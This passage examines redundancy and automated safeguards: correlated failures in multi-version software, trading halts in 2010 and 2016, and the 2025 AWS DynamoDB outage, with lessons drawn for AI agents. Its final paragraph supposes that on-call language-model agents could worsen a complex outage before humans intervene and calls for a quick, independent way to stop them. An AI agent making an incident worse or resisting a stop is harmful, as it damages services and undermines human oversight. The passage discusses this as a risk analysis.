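In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They could find no sign that the critics had tested whether programs failed independently. The critics had counted identical faults in the programs' code, but two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. A group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics,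 later ran 20 other programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson's conclusion has held up, but it is narrower than many summaries suggest. They rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that versions of one program fail independently. They did not conclude that voting is useless. In figures from their reply, groups of three versions failed on average about 0.004% of the time, compared with 0.07% for a single version. The groups therefore failed roughly 18 times less often than a single version, but at least 25 times more often than they would have if versions failed independently. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to about 6% of a version's failures coming from a shared cause.

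The critics also reasonably objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. A system that can stop safely may benefit from such disagreement. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed, because the crew could land without it. Sending a claim to a person when assessors disagree on the amount works the same way.

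For AI agents, the 6% is probably too optimistic. The students were different people working alone, while agents often share a model and a prompt. Even models from different vendors give the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

### Trading halts that helped and harmed

Stock and futures exchanges halt trading to stop a cascade of selling. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the official investigation, a mutual fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume but not to price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly sold them to one another, which increased the volume and made the program sell faster.

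At 2:45 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause may have given buyers time to return, but this single event can't show what would have happened without it.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which traded on other exchanges. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some as low as a cent, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The market-wide halt for shares never took effect because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, short of the 10% threshold. Regulators then introduced halts for single shares that apply on every exchange. An organisation that can pause only its own agents has the same problem as the futures exchange, because agents elsewhere keep acting on what they have already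 received.

China had a worse experience with circuit breakers in January 2016. Its new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. On 7 January the breaker closed the market within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

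The breaker probably encouraged the selling it was meant to stop. Once prices had fallen by 5%, the second limit was only two percentage points away, so anyone who feared being unable to sell for the rest of the day had a reason to sell immediately. Other causes also contributed, since Chinese shares kept falling later that month without the breaker. In the United States, the first two limits are now 7% and 13%. Trading halted across the market on four days in March 2020, and prices did not reach the second limit on any of them.

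The pull towards a limit depends on participants who know the rule and compete to act before it applies. Agents that all work for one insurer have little reason to race one another, but customers' agents might race if they learned that the desk stops paying once it has spent a certain amount in a day. After a storm, they could then rush to file claims just when the desk was most likely to make mistakes.

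### How redundant automation disabled part of Amazon's cloud

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 involved automated components that each followed their instructions. No language model is known to have played a part. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. One component, the Planner, regularly writes plans that assign traffic to servers. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work can continue if one copy fails.

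On the night of 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main regional address.
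4. The second Enactor ran its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. This removed every server from the address.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the address by hand. The slow Enactor's error resembles that of the purchasing agent in Reid and colleagues' example, which checked its spending limit once and then closed a deal after the limit had changed. A second check just before the action would have helped in both cases.

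DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, so roughly four fifths of it came after the original fault was fixed.

| Service | Disrupted (Pacific time) | What kept it going |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | An empty address that automation could not repair |
| Starting new virtual servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | A backlog of failed retries, then delayed network settings |
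| Network load balancers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Health checks that removed working equipment |

The middle stage shows how recovery can cause a second failure. Amazon's management software has to renew a lease on each physical server before it can start anything new there. Many leases had expired during the first fault, and when DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all. The renewals took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting the software at 4:14 am.

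Other safeguards failed in ways that outside tests might not have revealed. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and the site locked out legitimate customers. Some customers of a data service also lost access in every AWS region, because an unsuspected defect made the service rely on the same interface in Virginia.

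ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Amazon, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the many services affected. A company with three agents from different vendors could still lose all of them in such an outage if every vendor, or the company's own database, depended on the affected region.

AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and said it would fix the timing flaw before restarting them. It also promised to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test recovery of the lease software. These remedies address the later stages of the cascade as well as its trigger, but the summary was written too early to show whether they work.

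The outage gives some support to Perrow's normal accident theory, because the second Enactor, which deleted the plan, was there for redundancy. But AWS does not report how many failures the extra Enactors had prevented, so the outage does not show that a single Enactor would have been safer.

Language-model agents could make such incidents harder to end. Some engineers want agents to respond first when a service fails and to call a person only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, predicts that agents will solve many routine problems but will one day make a complex one worse before anyone steps in. People would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done to it, possibly while the agents were still trying to fix it. The AWS engineers faced a milder version of this problem at 9:36 am, when they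 had to turn off the automatic removal of load-balancing equipment because it was taking working equipment out of service. A company that puts agents on call would need an equally quick way to stop them, and the method should not depend on the service that has failed.
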